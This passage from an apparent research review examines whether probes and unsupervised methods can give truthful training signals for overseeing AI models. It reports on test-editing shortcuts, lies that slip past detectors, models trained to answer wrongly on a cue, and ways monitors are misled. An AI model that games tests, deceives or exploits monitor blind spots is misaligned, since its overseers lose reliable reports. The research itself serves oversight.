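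On problems where the model could edit the tests, detectors fitted to successful shortcuts identified them with AUROCs between 0.882 and 0.987. The same detectors scored only 0.133 to 0.650 at ranking all attempted shortcuts above other work, so some tended to rank attempts below other work. Detectors fitted to attempts scored 0.962 to 0.998 on that task. The model's activations contained the information needed for either task, and the labels determined which task the detector learned. Hidden tests could establish whether a shortcut had worked, but for most of the data the researchers relied on GPT-5.4 to decide whether the model had tried one.

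The remaining source is a stronger judge, as when Gemini with web search grades Gemma. The developer doesn't need to know the answers, only that the judge is reliable enough to trust over the model in training. Once the model in training is the most capable one available, there is no stronger judge, but a weaker one may still have more time or better tools, such as web search.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) simulates a developer who can afford a good judge only some of the time. A lie detector reads the model's activations. If it flags an answer, the label reflects an expensive judge who prefers the truth, and otherwise it reflects a cheap one who falls for plausible lies. An undetected lie then beats a truthful answer about 73% of the time, and a flagged lie does so about 12% of the time. If the detector misses a fraction m of the lies and raises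 no false alarms, the chance that a lie wins is

0.73m + 0.12(1 − m)

This stays below one half as long as m is below about 0.62, so even a mediocre detector makes the labels favour truth on average. But an average error rate can hide a kind of lie that the detector always misses. The labels would favour that kind 73% of the time, and training would encourage it, as the inheritance argument predicts.

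Premise 2 is therefore too narrow. A supervisor can label a proof that no person can follow, either by telling the model to insert a flaw or by running a proof checker. But every label depends on something the supervisor can arrange, verify or delegate. None of these methods directly labels whether a model given no special instruction was sincerely trying to get the proof right.

### Which variable the fitting finds

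Premise 3 is hard to deny. In the hallucination experiment, a probe that detected Gemma's confidence in a claim would match many of the labels for truth. Gemini's verdicts separate confidence from truth when Gemma is confidently wrong and Gemini catches the mistake. They are less able to separate true claims from claims that are well documented online, because Gemini bases its verdicts on web search results.

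Prasad and colleagues respond to premise 4, that nothing in the fitting favours the intended variable. They accept that a large, flexible reward model can fit limited data in many ways, some of which generalize badly or can be exploited by the model being trained. Their probes are much less flexible, so they can learn fewer of these solutions. The probes also start from features that Gemma learned during pretraining. If one of those features already tracks whether a claim is true, reusing it takes less data than constructing a substitute.

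There is some evidence that probes reuse existing features. Xie and colleagues' probe scored 0.805 when fitted with labels from only 100 science questions, and 0.834 with 1,000. Since ten times the data improved the score so little, the probe probably relies on something the network already represented.

The probes in the hallucination experiment, however, are far more flexible than a linear probe, which has only a single list of weights. The classification probe has 16 attention heads and an internal width of 2,048, which implies millions of weights, and the localisation probe is a four-layer transformer. Both are still tiny compared with a 12-billion-parameter reward model.

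Simplicity also helps only if the intended variable is simpler to read than the alternatives. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that several shortcuts in reward models lie along roughly linear directions, including biases related to an answer's length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an option. A linear probe could learn any of these as easily as it could learn quality. The researchers reduced the biases by removing those directions from the activations. Other failures did not correspond to a single direction, and the repair requires someone to identify the shortcut first. People can notice that a reward model prefers long answers, but they would have much more trouble noticing that it prefers errors they cannot see.

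So premise 4 is false as stated, because fitting a small probe favours variables that the network represents prominently and that a simple formula can read. Whether "true" is more prominent than "a reviewer would accept this" depends on the network and the labelled examples, and neither the inheritance argument nor the appeal to simplicity settles it.

### Whether a signal can do better than its labels

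On ordinary material, training on a probe's labels can sometimes work better than training on the labels they replace. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used probes to label pairs of chatbot answers and trained small models on the results. Four annotators then compared these models with ones trained on the original 50,000 labels. They preferred the models trained on the probe's labels when the training algorithm was IPO, but preferred those trained on the original labels when it was DPO. One possible reason for the IPO result is that the probe smoothed out random errors. The inheritance argument allows for this, because it is about errors that follow a pattern. The annotators were also judging only work that people can judge.

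The 58% reduction in hallucinations does not test step 5 either, because Gemini graded the final results with the same prompts and tools that had produced the labels. If Gemini and the probe both classify a false claim as true, the evaluation records a success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 random examples by hand, repeating the web searches themselves, which makes widespread error unlikely. But because people could verify these claims, the experiment provides little evidence about claims that they could not.

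Xie and colleagues have a more independent check. Training on their probe's reward raised a model's score from 0.232 to 0.643 on science questions graded by GPT-4o, compared with 0.594 for training on the written verdicts of an 8-billion-parameter judge. The trained model also improved from 33.5% to 38.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions whose answer key did not come from GPT-4o. This gain is modest, but it suggests that the model learned more than how to score well with its grader. However, the benchmark measures the trained model's answers, not the probe's verdicts on cases that GPT-4o gets wrong. A direct test of step 5 would fit a probe to a weak supervisor's labels, then score it on questions that the supervisor cannot answer but the experimenters can.

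## Whether a signal fitted on easy cases holds on hard ones

Easy-to-hard transfer means fitting a probe on cases people can label and applying it to cases they cannot. The probe could be more accurate than the people who labelled its examples if the model has a single internal variable for truth. A probe fitted on claims people can check, such as sums and the locations of cities, would pick up that variable and still read it when the model processes a proof that nobody can follow.

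For this to work, four things have to hold:

- By the point where the probe reads the activations, the model has worked out whether the hard claim is true.
- The model represents the answer along the same direction as it does for easy claims.
- The fitting finds that direction, and not a stand-in that matches it only on easy claims.
- The direction keeps its meaning when the model's own answer is false.

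There is some theoretical reason to expect a shared direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studies a one-layer network trained on sequences that contain two subjects, each followed by an attribute. In most sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. A wrong first attribute therefore indicates that the second is unpredictable, and the network develops a truth direction that adjusts its confidence in the second. However, the "correct" attribute in this toy setup is just the one that usually follows the subject, so a misconception that people repeat often enough would presumably count as true.

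### Alice and Bob

Mallen and colleagues built models that can answer correctly but give a wrong answer on cue. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model learns to answer correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a particular mistake if it contains Bob. In the addition set, a model given Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 12 + 34 = 56 and rejects 12 + 34 = 46. In another set, the model has to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second, and when given Bob's name it bases its answer only on whether the second sentence contains words such as "not" and "never".

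The researchers ranked the questions by difficulty and called the easiest quarter easy and the hardest quarter hard. Hard sums involve larger numbers, for example, and some hard geography questions concern smaller towns. In the main test, they fitted a probe on Alice's easy questions, with correct labels, and applied it to Bob's hard ones. The probe could learn to detect either whether a statement is true or whether the model is about to call it true, because the two almost always match on Alice's questions, but they can differ on Bob's.

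The results use a measure called performance gap recovered, adapted from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*:

performance gap recovered = (method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe fitted to Bob's wrong labels averaged an AUROC of 0.53 when scored against the truth, which sets the floor. A probe fitted to correct labels in Alice's prompts sets the ceiling at 0.87. The best method scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, recovering about three quarters of the gap between floor and ceiling.

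| Method | From Alice's questions to Bob's, all difficulties | From Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Difference of means | 76% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Two methods based on consistency, with labels used only to decide which end means "true" | 66% each | 54% each |

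To make a contrast pair, the researchers append each of the two possible answers to the question, then give the probe the activations from both versions. Linear discriminant analysis takes the difference between the class means and corrects it for how activations vary within each class.

Early layers carried little signal. Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth in Bob's prompts, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the false answer the model was about to give. The figures in the table come from the earliest layer where the probe scores nearly as well as it does at its best layer, measured on questions like those used for fitting. If the best layer scores 0.90, the rule picks the first layer that scores at least 0.88. A developer could apply this rule without knowing the answer to any hard question. But Mallen and colleagues proposed it partly because they had seen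 middle layers transfer better, and they needed the answers to the hard questions to see that.

Results also varied by subject. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on science questions and 49% on subtraction. The percentages for two of the datasets mean little because Bob's mistakes were hard to learn and the floor was almost as high as the ceiling.

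When the researchers fitted a probe on Bob's own prompts with correct labels, it recovered 98% of the gap. The model therefore contained the information, but the probes fitted on Alice's easy questions missed some of it.

Mallen and colleagues also tried flagging unreliable answers without determining the right answer. They recorded the probe scores at every layer for Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case fell from that pattern. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. They were close to perfect on most datasets where the two characters behaved very differently and noticeably worse where the model had not learned to make Bob's mistakes, so they probably responded to the behaviour and not only to the name Bob.

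This is good evidence that a probe can track truth when the model's output does not. For most of these models, at well-chosen layers, it rules out the possibility that the probe is tracking the model's own answer instead of the truth. It does not test whether the probe is tracking what a reviewer would accept, which is the alternative that matters most to the inheritance argument, because all of the labels were correct.

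The fine-tuning may also have made the task easier. It trained each network to produce the right answer whenever Alice appeared, which would encourage the network to keep that answer available. Mallen and colleagues doubt that a model could keep every character's beliefs readable in every context. They also describe a case their experiment doesn't cover, in which a model never relies on truth and might instead rely on something that agrees with truth on every question people can check. Such a model would provide none of the examples of truthful answering that the probe learns from in Alice's prompts.

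### More knowledge and more steps

Later work supports the idea that more capable models represent truth more consistently. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, probes fitted on plain statements failed on the negated versions for all six topics in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Success meant only an AUROC above 0.5, so this is better evidence of a trend than of reliability. *How High Is 0.6?* gives firmer evidence for larger models. Probes fitted on plain and negated statements about cities were 96% accurate on negated translations in a 13-billion-parameter model and 99% accurate in a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 50% for a classifier given only the wording.

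Probes fitted on simple statements can also transfer to harder subjects. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested such probes in Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, and they generally ranked answers better than probes fitted on MMLU itself. The practical benefit was modest. On trivia questions, 55% of the model's answers were right, compared with 64% of the answers the probe accepted, which were 80% of the total.

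These tests mostly changed the topic or the phrasing. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) instead changed how many steps a model needs to judge a claim. All of its factual statements depend on knowing which country a city is in. The easiest are claims that a city is in a particular country. Harder ones negate such a claim or join two of them, and the hardest require counting, as in "exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A separate series uses equations with one, two or three operations.

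In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted on single facts transferred well to negations and pairs of facts, but poorly to counts over five cities. Fitting on a somewhat harder task, counts over two cities, did not help. That probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city statements, whereas a probe fitted on those statements scored 0.82. So the model represented whether the five-city statements were true, but along a direction that fitting on easier examples did not recover.

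Some of the arithmetic probes failed for a different reason. Probes fitted on two-operation equations scored below 0.65 on three-operation ones. But when the prompt asked the model whether an equation was correct, even a probe fitted on three-operation equations scored only 0.59, so a linear probe had little to read. Better labels or a better choice of direction would not fix that. Letting the model write out its working might, because the probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

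The same experiments show how easily checking a probe on easy cases could mislead a supervisor. Probes for single facts were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes had an AUROC near zero on negated statements, meaning they ranked nearly every false one above the true ones. The early probes had learned something closer to "this city goes with this country", which their scores on plain statements would not have revealed.

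Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and their harder statements were also longer, which could explain part of the drop. A larger model might do the counting earlier and represent the result the way it represents a simple fact. The trend in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* makes this plausible, but it comes from negation, which requires hardly any extra computation. There are also problems besides difficulty. Canavan and colleagues found that no method they tried, including probes fitted on an easier task, was reliable on datasets built to resemble real oversight.

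### Training on easy questions

Developers can also train the model itself on easy questions and see whether it does better on hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared training on easy data, on hard data and on none. They always tested on hard questions and computed

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

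where each term is the model's accuracy after that kind of training. If a model gets 50% with no examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap.

The questions came from school science, university-level science, general knowledge and mathematics word problems. The researchers measured difficulty in several ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. In most of these comparisons, easy data recovered 70% to 100% of the gap in Llama-2-70B. Results were similar whether the researchers put about ten examples in the prompt, fine-tuned the model, or fitted a linear probe on 160 questions.

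Hase and colleagues tested whether the examples only teach the model what form an answer should take. They used trivially simple examples in the same format and found that the difficulty of the examples still affected the results. They think that easy examples prompt the model to use what it already knows, perhaps through a general representation of truth. Probes would benefit from such a representation, but accuracy alone cannot show which representation the model used.

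Recovery seemed to decline as the gap in difficulty grew. On university science questions, it was 74% when the examples in the prompt came from eighth-grade science and 57% when they came from third-grade science. Burns and colleagues found a clearer limit in chess. Chess puzzles have difficulty ratings based on how people do on them. Models trained on easy puzzles improved on somewhat harder ones, often up to a rating of about 1,500. On puzzles rated 2,000 or more, they did about as well as models with no puzzle training, or slightly worse.

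Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, challenge the more optimistic result. They measured difficulty from the recorded answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The method estimates a model's ability, θ, and a question's difficulty, β, together. The study sorted each benchmark's questions into ten difficulty levels, fine-tuned models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Fine-tuning helped most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap between levels grew, and sometimes the model did worse than it had without fine-tuning.

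The two studies disagree partly because they define "hard" differently. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty had little relation to what is difficult for models. Many of the "hard" questions in the earlier study may therefore have been easy for the model, which had already learned the answers and needed little help to give them. But human difficulty still matters for supervision because it determines which cases people can label. Easy-to-hard transfer is most promising for questions that people cannot answer but that are easy for the model. The newer results give less reason for optimism about questions that are hard for both.

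Neither result establishes whether a probe fitted on easy cases stays accurate on hard ones. Kordi and colleagues changed all of the model's weights, which can damage abilities it already had, while a probe doesn't change the model. On one benchmark, training at any difficulty level had almost no effect on performance at the other levels, so there was little improvement to transfer.

### Learning from a supervisor who makes mistakes

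Easy questions with correct labels avoid the problem of flawed labels. Burns and colleagues took on that problem by replacing the human supervisor with a weak model:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a much stronger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

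In this setting, performance gap recovered is 0% when the student is only as accurate as its weak supervisor, and 100% when it is as accurate as the copy trained on correct answers. At 100%, the supervisor's mistakes did not reduce the student's accuracy.

One of their smaller experiments is close to a direct test of the inheritance argument, because the student was a linear probe. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled 40,000 photographs. The researchers fitted a probe to these labels using the frozen activations of a stronger vision network. On new photographs, AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time and the probe 64.2%. A probe fitted to correct labels reached 74.9%, so

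(64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 41.5%

The probe did better than the supervisor whose labels it learned from. Step 5 of the inheritance argument, that a signal is no better than its supervisor, therefore does not always hold.

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, and results depended heavily on the task. Across 22 language benchmarks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 40% when student and supervisor were closer in size. Results were worst on the third task, reward modelling for a chatbot, where recovery was usually about 10%. Of the three tasks, this is the most similar to grading a model's work.

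Burns and colleagues improved the language results by letting the student disagree with its supervisor. They changed the loss to

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

where f is the student's prediction, w is the weak label, and f̂ is the student's own prediction rounded to yes or no. CE, the cross-entropy, measures how badly two predictions match, and α sets how much the student trusts itself. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, median recovery rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The rounding treated half of each batch as "yes", which suited these balanced datasets. A developer looking for rare cases of deception would not know the right proportion.

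A student is more likely to copy its supervisor's mistakes when they are predictable. Burns and colleagues showed this with probes on science questions. In one version, the supervisor was a probe that saw only some of the numbers in the student's activations, so the student could reproduce all its mistakes, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. In another version, the researchers started with correct labels and flipped some at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the first supervisor's. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels. The two kinds of error correspond to the popular misconceptions and random slips in the example of a thousand labelled claims, and the results differed as predicted.

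Burns and colleagues point out two ways their experiments differ from people supervising a more capable model. The first is that human errors may be much easier to copy than a small model's errors. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including our misconceptions, but little in its training teaches it how a smaller model gets things wrong. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. That trend could reverse with human supervisors, since larger models are better at predicting people. In role-playing experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues, a historical figure's beliefs affected the truth probe's scores, which gives some support to this worry.

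The second disanalogy is that the strong model had already learned from people who could do the tasks. Its training text probably included science questions like those in the benchmarks, along with good answers. Knowledge that a model develops without human examples might be harder to draw out. The AlexNet experiment partly answers this concern, since the stronger vision network had learned from images without category labels, but recognising objects in photographs is very different from judging a proof.

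Another of their results suggests that probes can be useful even after flawed training. On a subset of the language tasks, probes fitted with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original strong model. After the model had trained on weak labels, new probes fitted with correct labels reached 78%, while training the whole model on correct answers gave 82%. Training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations. The developer would still need correct labels to fit the probes, and if humans couldn't judge the hard cases, those labels would have to come from easy cases.

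### Hard questions that people have already answered

All of these experiments needed an answer key for their hard cases. Mallen and colleagues explain that they could not work in areas where human experts struggle, because they would have had nothing to score the probes against. Most of their models also could not produce work that people find hard to evaluate. Hase and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort can answer reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems. They also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in training.

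Even a perfect score would therefore not show whether the signal tracks the truth or only what the experts who wrote the answer key would accept, however hard the exam. The corrected labels in the example of a thousand claims have the same limit. So does a key computed by a program for large sums, because anyone with a calculator would agree with it.

A better test needs questions that people get wrong but whose answers are known. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes one such task, on which five annotators labelled test examples with only 60% accuracy. A probe that scored far above 60% on it could not have done so by copying those annotators' beliefs.

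## Signals fitted without human labels

Fitting a training signal without human labels keeps human labeling mistakes out of it. Unsupervised elicitation tries to find what a model represents as true by checking whether its answers are consistent with one another. For example, a researcher who cannot follow a proof still knows that it is either valid or invalid. The researcher could therefore search the model's activations for a variable that always gives a statement and its negation opposite values, and hope that this variable represents whether the statement is true.

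Some methods avoid human labels in other ways. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, teach a model to review its own answers using verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has seen the hidden prompts behind those answers. A signal trained this way could inherit the stronger model's errors, just as it could inherit a human's. Autoencoders that describe activations in words also need no labels, but their training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations, whether or not the descriptions are true.

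### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search a year before the weak-to-strong experiments, which Burns also led. It fits a linear probe in four steps:

1. Make a contrast pair from each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activation at the last token.
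3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. The paired texts differ both in their last word and in whether they are true. This step, called normalisation, is meant to remove the difference in wording and leave the difference in truth.
4. Fit a probe that turns each activation into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, and choose its weights to minimize the average of

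(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could manage that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. For a single question, the loss works out as follows:

| p⁺ ("Yes" is true) | p⁻ ("No" is true) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |
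| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |

The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, "Yes" gets a probability of 0.85. Swapping the two values reverses the answer but leaves the loss at 0.05, so the method can sort statements into two groups without determining which group is true.

Burns and colleagues decided which group of statements was true and which was false by choosing the assignment with the higher accuracy on the test set, which requires labels. They also describe a method that needs no labels. Suppose "cats are mammals" and "cats are birds" fall into different groups. One of them must be false, so "cats are mammals and cats are birds" is false, and the group containing that combined statement is the false one. This works only if the model can evaluate combined statements.

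Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe fitted with correct labels was right 83.7% of the time. In another test, the prompt began with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Starting the prompt with correct answers instead had a similar effect on the model, so the absurd answers may have distracted it rather than led it to imitate falsehoods.

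In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns argues that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones and might recover superhuman beliefs from a model's activations. The experiments could not test this because all ten datasets had answer keys and none involved a model that was actively lying.

### Internal coherence maximization

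Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, apply the idea to whole sets of labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization, works from the model's output probabilities and not from its activations, but it bears on probes because it produces labels that a developer could use to fit one. It looks for the set of labels D with the highest score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

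P(D) is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each label in D when predicting it from all the other labelled examples. This term, mutual predictability, is high when the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model recognises. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked true, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without I(D), the method could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

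Trying every set of labels would take too long, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. Suppose it has marked "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7" as true and next draws "5 + 5 = 10". The two claims about 5 + 5 cannot both be true, so it compares the consistent ways of labelling them. Marking "5 + 5 = 10" as true and "5 + 5 = 8" as false fits better with "3 + 4 = 7", so the algorithm corrects its earlier mistake. It keeps any change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it escape bad starting points. In the first version of the paper, starting with entirely wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately.

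The researchers then trained models on these labels, or put the labels in the prompt, and compared the results with those from "golden" labels, taken from a benchmark's answer key, and human labels from ordinary annotators. The new labels did as well as golden ones for judging mathematics solutions and for TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions. They did better than human labels for judging which of two chatbot answers was more helpful and harmless. But the standard of correctness there was a majority vote of four people, while each human training label came from one person, so the method may simply have avoided some of the noise in individual judgements.

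Five annotators were only 60% accurate at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. Training on the model's own labels gave 80% accuracy, the same as training on golden labels. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so the answer key did not depend on anyone's ability to guess it. This is good evidence that a method without human labels can do better than people on a task where people are poor judges. However, the designers still had to name the concept by asking which author was more likely to be male.

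The researchers also built a task on which the method should fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. The labels were no better than chance, because nothing in the poems could show that the designers' standard for a good poem differed from the model's.

In the first version of the paper, the researchers also trained a reward model without human labels. It was 75.0% accurate on a standard benchmark, compared with 72.2% for one trained on the human labels used to develop Claude 3.5 Haiku. An assistant trained with the unsupervised reward model won 60% of comparisons against one trained with the human-supervised model. A later version repeated the comparison with Claude 4 Sonnet, and the two assistants did equally well on average. The unsupervised one was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and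 code. In both versions, the judge was a reward model that Anthropic had built to train one of its released models, so the results do not show whether the unsupervised reward was right where that judge was wrong.

### Other variables that satisfy the conditions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, object that many features besides truth satisfy the same consistency conditions. They prove this for contrast-consistent search. Let h be any way of assigning 0 or 1 to questions, such as 1 if the question contains an even number of letters. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then the loss is

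(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0 = 0

A probe that counts letters can therefore have a perfect loss, so a low loss is no evidence that the probe has found truth. The proof does not show that a linear probe could compute every such feature, or that fitting would find it. Which feature the fitting finds depends on what is prominent in the activations, as it does for labelled probes.

Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to film reviews and fitted unsupervised probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They first ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the contrast-consistent probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

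In a more realistic version, the prompt described an expert called Alice (unrelated to the Alice of the quirky models) whose answers everyone copies. A sentence after each review gave Alice's opinion of it, positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion and no longer tracked the review's sentiment. They may not have found a representation of her beliefs, because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer.

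Another experiment makes that explanation less likely, because Alice never states an opinion about the text being tested. In the prompt's examples, she classifies texts by topic correctly, except that she mislabels texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer, though they were accurate on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so chance determined whether a developer got the right answer or Alice's. Two simpler methods, which cluster the activations or find the direction in which they vary most, usually gave the right answer here, though they had followed Alice's opinions when she stated them.

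Probes fitted with correct labels worked well in all of these experiments. Alice's opinion of a film had no relation to the correct label, so a probe that tracked her opinion would have matched the labels poorly. Correct labels can't separate two concepts that always coincide in the fitting data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies models that answer allies truthfully and rivals falsely. A probe fitted with correct labels, but only on exchanges with allies, had an AUROC of 0.006 on exchanges with rivals at the final layer. It ranked nearly every case backwards, as expected if it had learned which answer the model was supposed to give. A probe fitted on both kinds of exchange scored 1.000.

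One response to the objection is to clean up the activations further. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the usual normalisation removes the most prominent difference within each pair, which is the wording of the answer, but that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. It proposes sorting the pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. Canavan and colleagues tried this on problems that included someone else's opinion, and it did not appreciably improve accuracy.

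Another option is to require more of truth than consistency under negation. "Banana" and "Shed" would probably fail a test that used combined statements. But a false belief system could pass, because somebody who believes that vaccines are harmful also rejects the claim that they are safe, and usually draws further conclusions that fit. A language model is likely to represent such belief systems because they help it predict what people write. Burns hoped that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, including the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people.

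Wen and colleagues say that mutual predictability addresses the problem, and their TruthfulQA results partly support this. Labels that followed popular misconceptions would score badly on that benchmark, yet with a 70-billion-parameter model the method did as well as the answer key. The model may therefore have found truth easier to recognise as a single rule than popular belief. But these misconceptions are well documented, and a model can learn from its training text that they are wrong. When nobody has yet corrected a mistake in writing, the widely held view might be more predictable than the true one.

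### Tests closer to real oversight

Most of the successful experiments used data in which truth was the most prominent difference, about half of the claims were true, and every question had an answer. Canavan and colleagues built datasets without these properties and used them to test contrast-consistent search, other unsupervised probes, and an easy-to-hard probe fitted on correctly labelled comparisons of numbers. They also tested bootstrapping, in which a model labels some examples, sees those labels in its prompt, and then labels the examples again. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, studied simple alternatives like bootstrapping to find out which parts of internal coherence maximization matter. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapping produces labels about as accurate as those from internal coherence maximization, with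 much less computation.

**Prominent features other than truth.** The first dataset paired a right and a wrong solution to each school mathematics problem. When the researchers added a sentence saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, changing the punctuation of one solution lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense lowered it by less than 2. A supervisor's opinion is therefore a particularly harmful distraction, and people often reveal their opinions when they ask a model for help.

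The researchers then used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The prompt asked whether each statement was correct, but the labels from almost every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The easy-to-hard probe also failed this way, although the labels it was trained on had nothing to do with politics. An 8-billion-parameter model may have lacked the information to tell whether many of the statements were accurate. It may also associate one side's politics with being right, in which case even a probe that correctly read the model's internal representation of truth would show a political bias. On a set of news-site comments, the prompt asked whether each comment was sexually explicit, but the labels from every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better.

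**Unbalanced examples.** A developer looking for malicious code will mostly have examples of harmless code. Canavan and colleagues imitated this with sequences of ten computer commands written by an AI agent, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which never used those sequences, scored 0.87 in Llama 3.1 70B. It scored only 0.67 in the 8-billion-parameter version, where contrast-consistent search could reach 0.75 with balanced training data.

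The 0.87 is the study's best evidence for fitting on easy cases. Surprisingly, a probe fitted on statements such as "fifty is larger than thirty" could help to detect malware. But the dataset contained at least one accidental clue, because a weaker model had written some of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. The researchers do not report whether any detector used this difference.

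An imbalance between correct and incorrect training claims can be expected to hurt contrast-consistent search. If every claim is correct, the version ending in "True" is always the true one, so subtracting the average activation of the "True" versions removes the signal for truth along with the signal for the word. On mathematics problems, the unsupervised probes got much worse when all the training claims were correct, but did as well as usual, or better, when all of them were incorrect. By the same reasoning they should have failed there too, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

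On the mixture of mathematics and political opinions, none of the methods was much more confident about the mathematics, even though the political questions had no correct answer. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, explains that the methods failed in different ways. Some unsupervised probes learned to tell mathematics from politics. Bootstrapping, which looks for a coherent set of labels, found one by marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. A supervisor who used the scores to decide which answers to trust would get no warning about the opinions.

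The researchers also tried two remedies. First, they fitted a probe by adding the contrast-consistent loss on the hard task to an ordinary loss on labelled easy examples. They hoped that consistency would identify the concepts that matter in the hard task and that the easy labels would rule out the wrong ones. Second, they combined 128 or 256 directions, in case truth was among them but was not the most prominent. They weighted each direction either by its agreement with the rest or by its performance on the easy examples.

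Combining directions in which the activations varied most avoided the political bias on the PolitiFact statements but failed on the news-site comments. Both remedies sometimes improved on the standard methods, but neither did so reliably. The study left out methods that fine-tune the model, including the weak-to-strong techniques, and all its models had to judge each claim immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

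### Failures without a warning

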